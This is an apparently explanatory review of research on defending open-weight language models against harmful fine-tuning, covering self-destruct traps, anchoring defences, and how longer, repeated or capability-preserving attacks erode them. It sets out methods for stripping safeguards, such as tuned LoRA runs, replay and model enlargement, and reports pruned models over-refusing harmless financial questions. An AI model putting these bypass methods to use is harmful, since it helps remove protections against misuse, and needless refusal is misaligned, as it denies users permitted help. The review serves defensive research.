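If a trap tolerates some harmful data in fine-tuning, attackers can use the same mixtures. In tests by Alssum and colleagues, an undefended model complied with most harmful requests after training on maths data that was one-tenth harmful. A trap that tolerated that proportion to spare honest users would spare the attacker too. A developer who wants to spare honest users therefore has to rely on anchoring against diluted attacks. Anchoring also kept the SEAM model mostly harmless when a fifth of the fine-tuning data was harmful.

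### Ordinary data that weakens safeguards

The main evidence against a clean separation between harmful and legitimate fine-tuning is that benign data can also make a model less safe. In *What is in Your Safe Data?*, He, Xia and Henderson (2024) searched ordinary instruction data for examples whose gradients or internal representations resembled those of harmful data. Springer and colleagues summarise the result as showing that training on only 100 benign examples could break a model's safeguards. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports that lists, bullet points and mathematical formats tended to do the most damage. This may be partly because harmful instructions are also often written as lists of steps.

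*Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) found the same effect in three models that accept speech and other sounds. Fine-tuning them on selected benign recordings raised the success rate of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around refusals) from below 10% to as much as 87%.

Springer and colleagues fine-tuned two small language models on seven datasets, ranging from summaries of conversations to openly harmful answers, and every dataset made the models more harmful. A group of three "seemingly benign" datasets did about as much damage as the openly harmful one. Two of the three consisted of bad medical advice and risky financial advice, so the label is generous. The third was a set of 100 ordinary instructions chosen with the gradient-matching method of He, Xia and Henderson. With full fine-tuning, the Fisher-based score that Springer and colleagues used to predict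 damage distinguished the bad advice from harmless data, but did not clearly distinguish the 100 instructions. A developer who used such a score to decide which updates should trigger a trap would have trouble with data like these instructions.

The theory that a training run can bend towards fragile directions also applies to traps. Ordinary fine-tuning could therefore set off a trap later in the run, and a developer who checks only the first few steps could miss this danger.

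Some defences increase the risk from benign data. *Safety-Anchored Fine-Tuning* reports that when the data contains no harmful examples, the perturbations Vaccine adds during training push the model's internal representations towards harmful behaviour. In one experiment, the attack success rate reached 99%.

These results show that ordinary data can make a model somewhat more compliant with harmful requests, but not that an honest user would trigger a trap. A trap could still be selective if it triggered only at a higher level of compliance. In tests by Qi and colleagues, ordinary instruction data raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate to about 32%. If a developer set the model to begin collapsing at a rate of 20%, that dataset would ruin it. If the threshold were 60%, an attacker could stop at 50% and keep a model that often complies.

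### A distinct mechanism for harmful answers

There is also good evidence that harmful and ordinary behaviour can be separated. Henderson and colleagues blocked one task and kept another, although both used the same biographies and differed only in their labels. Their model was a tiny classifier, but Wang and colleagues found that an undefended language model's gradients for harmful and ordinary data also differed clearly along the direction in which they varied most. The gradients looked inseparable along the next two directions. The ordinary data were general instructions, which are much easier to tell from harmful data than toxicology is.

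Stronger evidence comes from Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*. They looked for weights that a model needs in order to write harmful answers but not for much else. They began by removing the model's refusals and collecting its answers to 412 harmful requests. For each weight $W$, they then computed the score

$$I(W) = W \cdot \frac{\partial L_{\text{harm}}}{\partial W}$$

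where $L_{\text{harm}}$ is the average loss on those answers. Setting a weight to zero changes it by $-W$, so the loss changes by roughly $-I(W)$. A weight of 0.5 with a gradient of −0.2 scores −0.1, which means that removing it would raise the harmful loss by about 0.1. The most negative scores therefore mark the weights that contribute most to harmful answers.

They computed the size of the same score on 412 ordinary instructions and protected every weight that mattered for those. Then they set the remaining high-scoring harmful weights to zero. This removed about 0.0005% to 0.001% of all weights, or 40,000 to 80,000 in a model with 8 billion weights.

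The table shows how much pruning reduced harmfulness when it was allowed to lower accuracy on trivia questions by at most five percentage points. In every test, the researchers wrote the opening of a compliant answer for the model to continue. For the last column, they also removed the model's refusals to check that pruning had done more than make it refuse again.

| Model | Before instruction and safety training | After | After, refusals removed |
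| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 47.5% | 92.2% | 82.3% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 93.5% | 96.3% | 95.2% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 93.4% | 94.0% | 90.8% |
| Mistral-7B (no explicit safety training) | 18.3% | 65.5% | 12.2% |

Safety training seems to create much of this separation. The Qwen models already refused some requests before their instruction training, which may explain their high scores in the first column. In a series of OLMo-3-7B checkpoints, the separation survived the removal of refusals mainly in those taken after preference training, which teaches the model to prefer some answers to others. The separation also grew with size among Qwen models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters.

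Orgad and colleagues found that the weights involved in harmful output were largely shared across types of harm. Pruning the weights they had identified using malware requests also greatly reduced hate speech and instructions for physical harm, while removing a random set of similar size had almost no effect. However, they couldn't use the same method to remove factual knowledge without also weakening other abilities, so not every capability can be separated this way.

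These results are encouraging for the security firm. With the harmful-answer weights gone, the models could still largely recognise harmful requests and explain what was wrong with them, but they often refused to. When asked to explain why something is harmful, Qwen2.5-14B refused 99% of the time, up from 1% before the weights were removed. When the researchers bypassed these refusals, its explanations scored 3.9 out of 5 for quality, compared with 5.0 originally.

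Pruning also made models worse at handling legitimate subjects close to harmful ones. After pruning, Llama-3.1-8B refused 70.1% of harmless questions about financial advice, up from 2.3%. The two larger Qwen models still answered most of these questions but often apologised first. Toxicology might be affected in the same way, since it is also close to things that models learn to refuse, but Orgad and colleagues did not test it.

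### Why the link has to be artificial

If harmful answers depend on a small set of weights, a fine-tuning service could look for attacks by comparing how each run changes those weights with how ordinary customers' data changes them. It could then examine any unusual run. Because different types of harm share many of the weights, the check might catch kinds of attack the service did not anticipate. This is only a possibility, because the pruning study measured which weights a model needs for harmful answers, and harmful fine-tuning may change others.

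Ordinary fine-tuning could also produce false alarms. When Orgad and colleagues trained models on Dolly, a general instruction dataset, the undefended Llama model's harmfulness score rose to 0.30 on a scale from 0 to 1. A copy with the harmful-answer weights pruned reached only 0.04 after the same training. Benign training therefore seems to make the model less safe partly by reactivating the same mechanism. The check could miss other problems, too. Training on a narrow set of bad advice can cause emergent misalignment, in which a model misbehaves on unrelated subjects, and pruning the harmful-answer weights did not prevent it.

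For a self-destruction defence, this separation is a disadvantage. If harmful answers and general skills used the same weights, harmful training would disturb those skills, and the developer would only have to amplify the damage. With largely separate weights, an attacker can restore harmful behaviour and leave general skills mostly intact, which fits how little harmful fine-tuning degrades undefended models. The developer therefore has to link harmful behaviour to general skills, for example by making their gradients oppose each other, as SEAM does.

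An artificial link also has to be hard to remove. The model needs both the pruned weights and its general command of language to write harmful answers, so a developer might be able to tie the two together. But fine-tuning on just 30 harmful examples largely restored the pruned models' ability to give harmful answers, although some of these looked like harmful instructions but had no useful content. The models evidently had other ways to produce such answers, or could quickly relearn the old one.

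### Removing one programming skill

Reflection, an AI company, tested a related kind of selectivity in *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models* (Proud and Fram, 2026). Proud and Fram tried to remove Qwen3-8B's ability to write Perl, which stood in for a dangerous capability, without harming two neighbouring skills, Python and Bash. They measured performance by running the model's programs, and allowed the pass rates for Python and Bash to fall by at most ten percentage points each.

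The main method pushes the model's activations for Perl towards a random direction while keeping its activations for other material close to the original. In one run that edited all 36 layers, the model at first solved 93.9% of the Perl problems. Its performance declined slowly for hundreds of steps, then fell from 45.5% at step 367 to 11.4% at step 373. With RepNoise, performance dropped sharply within a single step in every run.

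The damage also spread to Bash. Proud and Fram set five new all-layer runs to stop automatically once Perl had deteriorated enough, but in three of them Bash exceeded its damage limit before Perl reached the target. They then added Bash to the material that training was supposed to preserve, but Bash still exceeded its limit first in all five further runs. When they edited only one layer, all five runs met the Perl target without exceeding the damage limits. But each of these models regained at least half of its lost performance after training on only eight examples.

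In these experiments, the developer damages Perl before release, so they test removal rather than self-destruction. The failure to protect Bash is still a concern, because Bash and Perl are about as close as malware analysis and malware writing. If training a model to write malware sets off a trap, training it on malware analysis may do so too. A developer would welcome a sudden collapse during an attack, but an honest user whose run came close to one might get no warning.

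How easily a capability can be separated from others may depend on the capability. Proud and Fram had more success removing facts about film directors, where every choice of layers gave at least two clean results in five runs. They also tried four methods that first locate the weights or features behind a concept, and none clearly beat less targeted edits. Orgad and colleagues also had difficulty isolating factual knowledge. Harmful answers may be unusually easy to separate because safety training has already set them apart, so we can't expect a subject such as toxicology to separate as easily.

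As a next step, Proud and Fram propose building refusals into the computations that a dangerous task requires, so that removing the refusals also damages the capability. This would create the kind of artificial link that self-destruction requires, but they haven't tested it yet.

### Where the benign tests fall short

The self-destruction papers mostly tested legitimate fine-tuning on classifying film reviews by sentiment, classifying news stories by topic and solving school mathematics problems. SEAM and CTRAP did well on these tasks, and SDD still performed well after training on ordinary ChatGPT conversations. These results are useful to a company that wants to sort product reviews but of little use to a hospital's toxicology department, because none of the datasets contains many questions that the model would normally refuse.

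SEAM's test on sensitive but harmless prompts comes closest to the hard cases, but it used LoRA, which did not trigger the collapse even with harmful data. The test therefore cannot show whether the defence selectively spares legitimate fine-tuning. To test this, researchers should first find settings at which harmful data ruin the defended model, then use exactly the same settings with data on toxicology or malware analysis.

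The length of the training run also matters. Harmful training made SEAM's model collapse once the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps reached 0.02 to 0.025. A legitimate run of 5,000 steps at a learning rate of $10^{-5}$ reaches 0.05, about twice as much. That is no problem if ordinary updates stay well away from the harmful direction, but training on sensitive data might move the weights partly along it. If a fifth of the movement went that way, 10,000 to 12,500 steps at that learning rate would move the weights as far in the harmful direction as the attack had when the model collapsed.

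### Accidental triggering and sabotage

An honest user who sets off a trap can usually download the model again, so a complete collapse mainly wastes time and computing power. The user might filter the data or lower the learning rate. If the subject of the data sets off the trap, neither may help, and the user would need a different model. A developer could offer vetted hospitals and security firms a version without the trap, but a single leak would give attackers that version too.

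Partial damage is more dangerous because it is harder to notice. In the weaker attacks, SEAM's model lost some general capability but still wrote normal text. A hospital whose fine-tuning data had a similar effect might start using the model and discover much later that it had become worse at calculating doses. Publishing the model with a warning and a list of general tests to run after fine-tuning would help. Attackers would read the warning too, but a determined one would probably discover the trap after one or two failed runs anyway.

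A trap also gives outsiders a way to sabotage someone else's model. Many organisations train on public datasets or customer conversations, which outsiders can add to. Harmful material in such data can already make an undefended model less safe. With a self-destruction defence, it might also destroy the model's ordinary skills, which would suit a competitor or vandal who has no use for a harmful model. Abbasi and colleagues showed that altered training images can make a classifier forget its earlier tasks even without a built-in trap, so a model with one could be an easier target.

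How much bad data a saboteur would need is unknown. SEAM's results suggest that making a fifth of the data harmful may not be enough when the rest is general instructions, but the calculation above gives a far lower threshold when the ordinary examples have small gradients. Systems that retrain automatically on user feedback would be most at risk, because a saboteur could keep adding material and nobody might check the model between updates. The organisation can limit the damage by screening new data, testing general skills regularly and keeping earlier copies of the weights. A fine-tuning service can do all of this for its customers, but users of an open-weight model have to do it themselves, which they can do only if they know the trap exists.

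## Whether the damage lasts under longer training and repair

A defence that spares honest users must also withstand an attacker who keeps training. The developer of an open-weight model fixes the weights before release, and the attacker then chooses how long to train. Training the defence for twice as long doesn't guarantee that it will hold, because the attacker can look at the result and train for longer. *A Few Steps Further* takes a check from research on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to fool a classifier. The evaluator doubles the number of attack steps and sees whether the attack succeeds more often. Most realistic attackers who can run 100 steps can also run 1,000.

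Self-destruction works as a defence only if general capability stays low for as long as the model complies with harmful requests, and neither further training nor deliberate repair restores that capability.

### The attacker that each defence assumes

Zloczower and colleagues found that the fifteen defences in their survey use only four kinds of loss function, which they call templates. Each one contains a simplified attacker. In the table, $L_{\text{align}}$ keeps the released model safe and useful, $L_c$ is the loss on ordinary tasks and $L_h$ the loss on harmful answers:

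| Template | Loss | What the developer prepares for | Methods |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Robust basin | $\max_{\delta \in \Delta} L_{\text{align}}(\theta + \delta) + \lambda L_c(\theta)$ | Any disturbance $\delta$ within a fixed limit | Vaccine, T-Vaccine, VAA, SAM-unlearning, LoX, AntiDote |
| Information removal | $L_{\text{align}}(\theta) - \beta L_h(\theta) + \alpha R_{\text{purge}}(\theta)$ | An attack that needs the model's present activations for harmful text | RepNoise, KT-IPA |
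| Look-ahead | $L_{\text{align}}(\theta) + \lambda R(\theta')$ | A short simulated attack that ends at $\theta'$ | MLAC, TAR, Booster, Antibody, CTRAP, KT-IPA |
| Coupling trap | $L_{\text{align}}(\theta) + L_{\text{couple}}(\theta)$ | An attack that damages ordinary skills because of a link at the released weights | SEAM, SDD |

$R_{\text{purge}}$ penalises useful structure in the activations for harmful text, and KT-IPA combines two templates. (The survey describes $L_{\text{align}}$ as always including ordinary prompts with ordinary answers. Neither SEAM nor SDD has such a term.)

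They therefore predict that every defence will erode. A basin covers disturbances only up to a certain size, and a simulated attack covers only a certain number of steps. SEAM sets the angle between two gradients only at the released weights. Nothing maintains these properties after release, so an attacker who trains for long enough should leave the region that the developer prepared.

That is a good reason to expect erosion, but not proof of it, because networks often perform well in conditions they weren't trained for. Henderson and colleagues simulated only 16 steps of attack on their tiny classifier, yet it resisted attackers who could train for up to 1,000 steps. Only experiments can show how far the protection extends.

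### Seventy-two longer attacks

Zloczower and colleagues tested six of the defences on four models (Llama-2-7B-chat, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen3-8B and Zephyr-7B-β). Vaccine, VAA and SAM-unlearning represent the robust basin, Booster and CTRAP represent the look-ahead template, and SDD represents the coupling trap. They attacked each defended model by fine-tuning it with LoRA on 9,000 harmful examples from BeaverTails, at each of three learning rates, for a total of 72 runs. Each run made three passes through the data, or 3,375 steps. They ran the same attacks on the undefended models for comparison.

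They measured the model at 21 points during each run. An automated judge scored how useful the model's answers to 1,000 harmful requests were, from 0 to 1, and harmfulness is the average of those scores. Capability is the average accuracy on four multiple-choice tests totalling 600 questions.

In all 72 runs, the model was more harmful at the end than at release, by an average of 0.372 (range 0.022 to 0.520). Most of the defended models became harmful during the first pass through the data, at about the same point as the undefended ones. On Llama-3.1 at the highest learning rate, the choice of defence made practically no difference to final harmfulness, with the six defended models finishing between 0.515 and 0.527 and the undefended model at 0.528.

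The count of 72 out of 72 is weaker evidence than it seems. A defended model usually starts close to zero, so almost any change counts as a rise, even one of 0.022, which would not interest an attacker. The size of the average rise and the comparison with undefended models are much stronger evidence.

For a self-destruction defence, a rise in harmfulness isn't even a failure, provided that capability collapses too. Only CTRAP and SDD belong to that group, which accounts for 24 of the 72 runs. These four cases, all at the highest learning rate, show how differently the two measures can move:

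| Defence and model | Harmfulness at release | Harmfulness at the end | Capability at release | Capability at the end |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vaccine on Llama-2 | 0.013 | 0.393 | 0.451 | 0.537 |
| CTRAP on Zephyr | 0.028 | 0.521 | 0.574 | 0.501 |
| VAA on Qwen3 | low | 0.241, after a peak of 0.363 | 0.455 | 0.255 |
| VAA on Zephyr | at most 0.069 | at most 0.069 | 0.425 | 0.378 |

The CTRAP result counts most against the idea of a trap. Yi and colleagues designed CTRAP so that a harmfully trained model would write "error" over and over. After 3,375 steps, the CTRAP model gave useful answers to harmful requests and had lost only 13% of its measured capability. That is slightly more than the 10% loss that Hossain and colleagues allow an attacker, but far from a collapse. The undefended Zephyr scored 0.664 at release. Installing the trap lowered that score by 0.090, and setting it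 off lowered it by a further 0.073, so honest users would have lost more capability from the installation than the attacker lost by triggering the trap.

Yi and colleagues attacked their own models with at most 500 harmful examples. The longer test used 18 times as many, and two of its three learning rates were higher, so the tests differ in more than training time. But an attacker can change all of these at once, so CTRAP has to withstand the combination.

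VAA on Zephyr is the clearest exception, since the model stayed harmless at every learning rate. But it was already 36% less capable than the undefended Zephyr before any attack, so some of that resistance may come from permanent damage. VAA on Qwen3 looks more like self-destruction, although VAA was designed as an anchoring method. The model's capability fell to about chance level, and its harmfulness fell after peaking. An attacker would save a copy at the peak, so the model's capability at that point is what matters.

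### What the long test leaves open

Each run used a single random seed, and the three learning rates are different attacks rather than repeats of one. Zloczower and colleagues used one dataset and one training objective. They chose the settings of four of the defences using the 600 capability questions, so those questions are not an independent measure. They trained the defended models themselves and had to adapt SAM-unlearning from a different task. Training stopped after three passes through the data, so VAA on Zephyr might fail with longer training.

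The biggest gap in the evidence on self-destruction is that the 72 long runs did not include SEAM. SEAM is also the method for which longer training is most likely to help the defender. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, Llama-2 collapsed once its weights had moved far enough, and it did not become both harmful and capable afterwards, even in a run of 50,000 very small steps. Their LoRA attacks never triggered a collapse, however, and the long runs all used LoRA. Running the same 3,375-step attack on a SEAM model would show whether it eventually collapses under LoRA, keeps refusing, or starts to comply while keeping its skills.

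Hossain and colleagues tested SDD more directly. They trained SDD versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B and searched for the settings that made each attack most harmful, counting only results that lowered the model's MMLU-Pro score by at most a tenth. The average harmfulness across attacks was within 0.04 of the undefended models'. An attacker can therefore get a compliant and capable model from SDD by trying several settings and keeping the best result. SDD models did lose their skills in some runs, but the defence works only if every attack has that effect.

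### How durability tests mislead

Qi, Wei and colleagues had warned earlier, in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), that such defences look stronger in their developers' own tests. They re-examined two anchoring defences, RepNoise and TAR, using the developers' released models. They mostly used the kinds of attack that the developers had claimed the defences could withstand.

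The original RepNoise evaluation fed the training examples to the model in a fixed order, so every repetition gave the same result. A later re-evaluation began by shuffling the order and running each attack five times. At two of the three learning rates, the most successful of the five runs left the RepNoise model almost as harmful as an undefended one. The TAR model had been trained to lose its knowledge of hazardous biology, and it scored about 25% on a multiple-choice test of that knowledge, the same as guessing. The original TAR paper reported that two of three attacks failed completely and that the third raised the score to about 45%. In the re-evaluation, the most successful of five runs exceeded 60% for all three attacks, close to the model's score before TAR training.

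The reported numbers all fell within the range of the repeated runs, so nobody had misreported anything. But a single run is weak evidence of how well a defence holds up against an attacker who can try repeatedly. If an attack fails 80% of the time, the chance that at least one of five attempts succeeds is $1 - 0.8^5$, or 67%.

The results also depended on other details of the evaluation. The same attack succeeded more consistently when run with a widely used training library instead of the developers' own code, and small changes to the training settings had a similar effect. An early TAR model that scored 25% in the standard question format scored above 45% when the evaluators put the questions in the model's normal chat format and read its full answers. A later version fixed this but became oversensitive to harmless biology questions.

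The TAR evaluation also averaged its results over 28 attacks, 20 of which were variations of one approach on one dataset. Only two used LoRA, which breaks the defence, so the average gave little weight to the most effective attack, the one an attacker would always use. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), which introduced TAR, concludes more optimistically that progress on tamper resistance is tractable.

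When attacks on TAR failed, the loss had spiked in the first few training steps. Qi and colleagues suspect that unusually large updates had broken the model, which would have looked like a successful self-destruct trap. With more stable training, the spike mostly disappeared and the attack worked. An attacker can avoid a collapse caused by unstable optimisation, so a developer who sees a model collapse should check that learning the harmful task caused it.

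Qi and colleagues compare good practice in evaluating defences to the ratings for burglar-resistant safes. One rating certifies that a safe can withstand an expert with common tools for 15 minutes, but does not cover an hour-long attack or other tools. Qi and colleagues recommend that developers state which changes to the model a defence covers, repeat attacks with different seeds, design attacks against the particular defence and emphasise the worst result. For a self-destruction defence, this is the most capable model that complied with harmful requests at any point in any run.

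Some developers now publish this kind of test themselves. *HARC* (2026) ties a model's internal representation of harmfulness to its representation of refusal. Its developers fine-tuned a protected Llama-3.1-8B on harmful examples and measured the success of jailbreak prompts every 20 steps. The protection was gone after about 160 examples, which is no better than ordinary safety training. Circuit breakers, a method that alters more of the model's activations, lasted for about 400. The developers explain that HARC changes only a small part of the model's internal state, which preserves capability and avoids needless refusals but leaves the attacker little to undo. If traps behave the same way, the changes that least disrupt the model for honest users will also be the easiest to remove.

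*The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) finds no sign in public disclosures that developers of leading open-weight models comprehensively test how dangerous their models are once someone has removed the safeguards.

### Repairing a damaged model

An attacker who has the original download can start again after a collapse, so repairing the collapsed model is worthwhile only if every run ends in collapse. The evidence on whether repair works is mixed. Wang and colleagues could not restore their collapsed SEAM model, but brief retraining restored the people's birthdays that Zheng and colleagues' model had "forgotten" and the programming skill that Proud and Fram had removed.

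Qi and colleagues restored much of the RepNoise model's ability to answer harmful questions by training it on 100 examples that contained no harmful questions or answers. They also restored much of the TAR model's accuracy on hazardous biology by training it only on text that the defence was meant to leave alone. They reason that unrelated data can't restore lost information, so the information must have stayed in the weights.

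By the same reasoning, a developer can test a trap by training the collapsed model on data that do not contain the lost skill, such as film reviews if the skill is arithmetic. If the model can then do arithmetic again, the collapse had only blocked access to the skill. A failed repair is weaker evidence that the skill is gone, because a different learning rate or better data might have restored it.

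### Using continual learning against the trap

A conceptual objection to the whole approach is that anyone who holds the weights can use continual-learning methods for preserving old skills. A self-destruction defence works only if harmful training causes forgetting even when the attacker tries to prevent it. Researchers will keep publishing and improving these methods because honest users want them too.

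The geometry of opposing gradients shows the difficulty. If the cosine between the harmful and benign gradients is $c$, the part of the harmful gradient that does not conflict with the benign one still lowers the harmful loss, at a fraction

$$1 - c^2$$

of the full rate for small steps. At a cosine of −0.8, that is 36%. At −0.99 it is 2%, so a developer who gets that close to perfect opposition makes the attack about fifty times slower. Only at exactly −1 does no such direction remain. Opposing gradients therefore make it slower to learn harmful behaviour without damage, but they don't rule it out.

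The objection that attackers could use continual-learning methods to prevent forgetting is weaker in practice, because these methods often fail, as the experiments with EWC and stored gradients showed. Preserving general capability also means protecting thousands of abilities, whereas most continual-learning experiments protect a few tasks. However, replay has worked well with small amounts of data, and an attacker doesn't need to protect abilities irrelevant to the attack, such as chemistry when the aim is fraud.

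The defenders' own tests do little to show whether the damage lasts. Wang and colleagues tried only a weak form of replay against SEAM and did not test attacks designed to preserve capability, which they left to future research. The attacker in the 72 long runs used no ordinary data, so those runs don't test such attacks either. A careful attacker might lose less capability than the careless one in those runs.

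A defence triggered by training does not protect against someone who, without training the model, gets it to output information it already contains, as Kuo and colleagues confirmed for SEAM.

### How much a change before release can slow later training

Theory offers some limits on what any defence of this kind can achieve. Rosati and colleagues start from a standard result about smooth, bowl-shaped losses. If the steepest curvature is $L$ and the starting weights are a distance $d$ from the best ones, the best method that uses only gradients comes within $\epsilon$ of the minimum after about

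$$k \approx d\,\sqrt{\frac{2L}{\epsilon}}$$

steps. A developer who wants to slow the attacker down can increase the distance or the curvature, or try to place the model in a bad local minimum that training can't leave. Such minima are rare in deep networks and very hard to find. Distance is difficult to increase because a pretrained model is already close to good weights for most tasks, and methods that tried to increase it have not worked. That leaves curvature, where doubling the number of steps takes four times as much.

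But the formula gives a number of steps that is enough, and an attacker may need fewer. Nguyen and colleagues make this point about the related argument from condition numbers. With curvatures of 10 and 0.1, the ratio is 100 regardless of where the weights that the attacker wants lie. Training is slow if they lie along the flat axis, but one step reaches them if they lie along the steep axis.

They derive a lower limit on the harmful loss during an attack, which depends on the ratio of the curvatures and the size of the harmful gradients at every step. For the attack to stay slow, the ratio has to be high and the gradients have to stay small. The developer can flatten the harmful loss around the released weights, but the limit also depends on gradients from much later in the attack, which the developer cannot control. This is a plausible mathematical explanation for the erosion that Zloczower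 and colleagues observed, at least for defences that work by slowing the attacker.

The main negative result is that an attacker can buy the speed back. Rosati and colleagues prove that if a defence works by enlarging the weight matrices up to a size $M$, an attacker who knows this can bring the size down to

$$M^{1/k}$$

by making the model about $k$ times larger. With $M$ at a million, a model three times the size brings it down to 100. The defender's effort grows exponentially while the attacker's grows linearly. In a test on a model with 360 million parameters, undoing the defence required enlarging the defended model by a factor of between four and ten. At the top of that range, each training step took 7.5 seconds instead of 2.7. They also argue that, under standard assumptions, enlarging the weight matrices is the only way to raise curvature without limit, so the result covers a broad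 class of defences.

No such theorem covers self-destruction, which is meant to ruin the result of training rather than delay it. But a rough calculation shows how little the defence training changes the weights. Wang and colleagues trained SEAM for 500 steps at a learning rate of $2 \times 10^{-5}$. Their optimiser moves each weight by roughly the learning rate at each step, so no weight should end up much more than 0.01 from where it started. When they attacked the undefended model for 250 steps at a learning rate of $5 \times 10^{-5}$, its weights moved by at most about 0.0125, and it became very harmful while keeping almost all its skills. There must therefore be a harmful and capable model whose weights are each within about 0.0225 of the defended model's. This distance is no greater than the weights had moved when the defended model collapsed under attack.

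The weights that the attacker wants are still near the model's current weights, but the trap makes training on harmful data miss them. This can still be an obstacle, and the one attempt by Wang and colleagues to train the trap away made the model worse. But the protection depends on how hard those weights are to find, and better methods could make them easier to find.

### Whether raising the cost is enough

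Supporters of these defences can reply that a defence does not have to be perfect to be useful. Locks and passwords only make crimes harder to commit, but they are still worth having. Qi and colleagues accept that RepNoise and TAR may make attacks harder in some cases, even though neither stops a determined attacker.

So far, defences have added little to the cost of an attack. Rosati and colleagues counted the training steps needed to raise a model's score above 60% on a test of hazardous biology. At one learning rate, an undefended Llama-3.1-8B needed 20 steps and a version with TAR needed 66. At the lowest rate they tried, the undefended model needed 93 steps and the TAR model still scored only 31% after 510, but an attacker can choose a higher rate. The undefended model also started with a higher score, so the comparison slightly overstates TAR's effect. An attack of thousands of steps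 may cost only tens of dollars, so going from 20 steps to 66 adds almost nothing to the cost.

A self-destruction defence could hinder attackers in other ways. They may waste several runs on ruined models and need some expertise to work out why. *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that these obstacles may shrink, because an attacker could ask another AI model to do the engineering. They also apply only once for each model, since after one skilled person gets past the trap and uploads the result, everyone else only needs to download it.

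The harder problem is that attackers can choose a different model. Let $c_d$ be the cost of making a harmful and capable model from the defended one, $c_u$ the cost of making one from the best undefended model, and $v$ what the defended model's extra capability is worth to the attacker. Tackling the trap makes sense only if

$$c_d - c_u < v$$

If the two models are equally good, $v$ is zero and even a small extra cost will make the attacker choose the undefended one. The defence then stops the attacker from using the developer's model but doesn't prevent the crime. Suppose the undefended model costs \$50 to convert and the defended one \$5,000. A fraudster who would earn an extra \$1,000 from the better model will use the undefended one, but a government that badly wants the better model will pay the \$5,000. Rosati and colleagues likewise expect even a substantial training cost to deter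 only attackers with little skill or money.

Undefended alternatives are currently easy to find. Hossain and colleagues made all 21 open-weight models in their study harmful with little loss of capability, and they note that the best open models trail the best closed ones by only several months. A trap would prevent more harm if the defended model were far more capable than every undefended one, but only until someone released a comparable model without a trap.

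Making harmful fine-tuning harder is more useful against people who aren't trying very hard. Rosati and colleagues distinguish security, which assumes a motivated attacker, from safety, which includes users who remove safeguards by accident. Existing defences do better on safety. When Hossain and colleagues limited the attack to 64 steps and made only 2% of the data harmful, a carefully tuned version of Booster cut Qwen3-8B's harmfulness from 0.56 to 0.07. Against the full attack, the tuned versions of Booster and TAR were as ineffective as the standard ones. However, Booster works by anchoring rather than self-destruction. Self-destruction is least useful for safety, because someone who weakens a model's safeguards by accident is better off with a model that still refuses than with one that has lost its skills.
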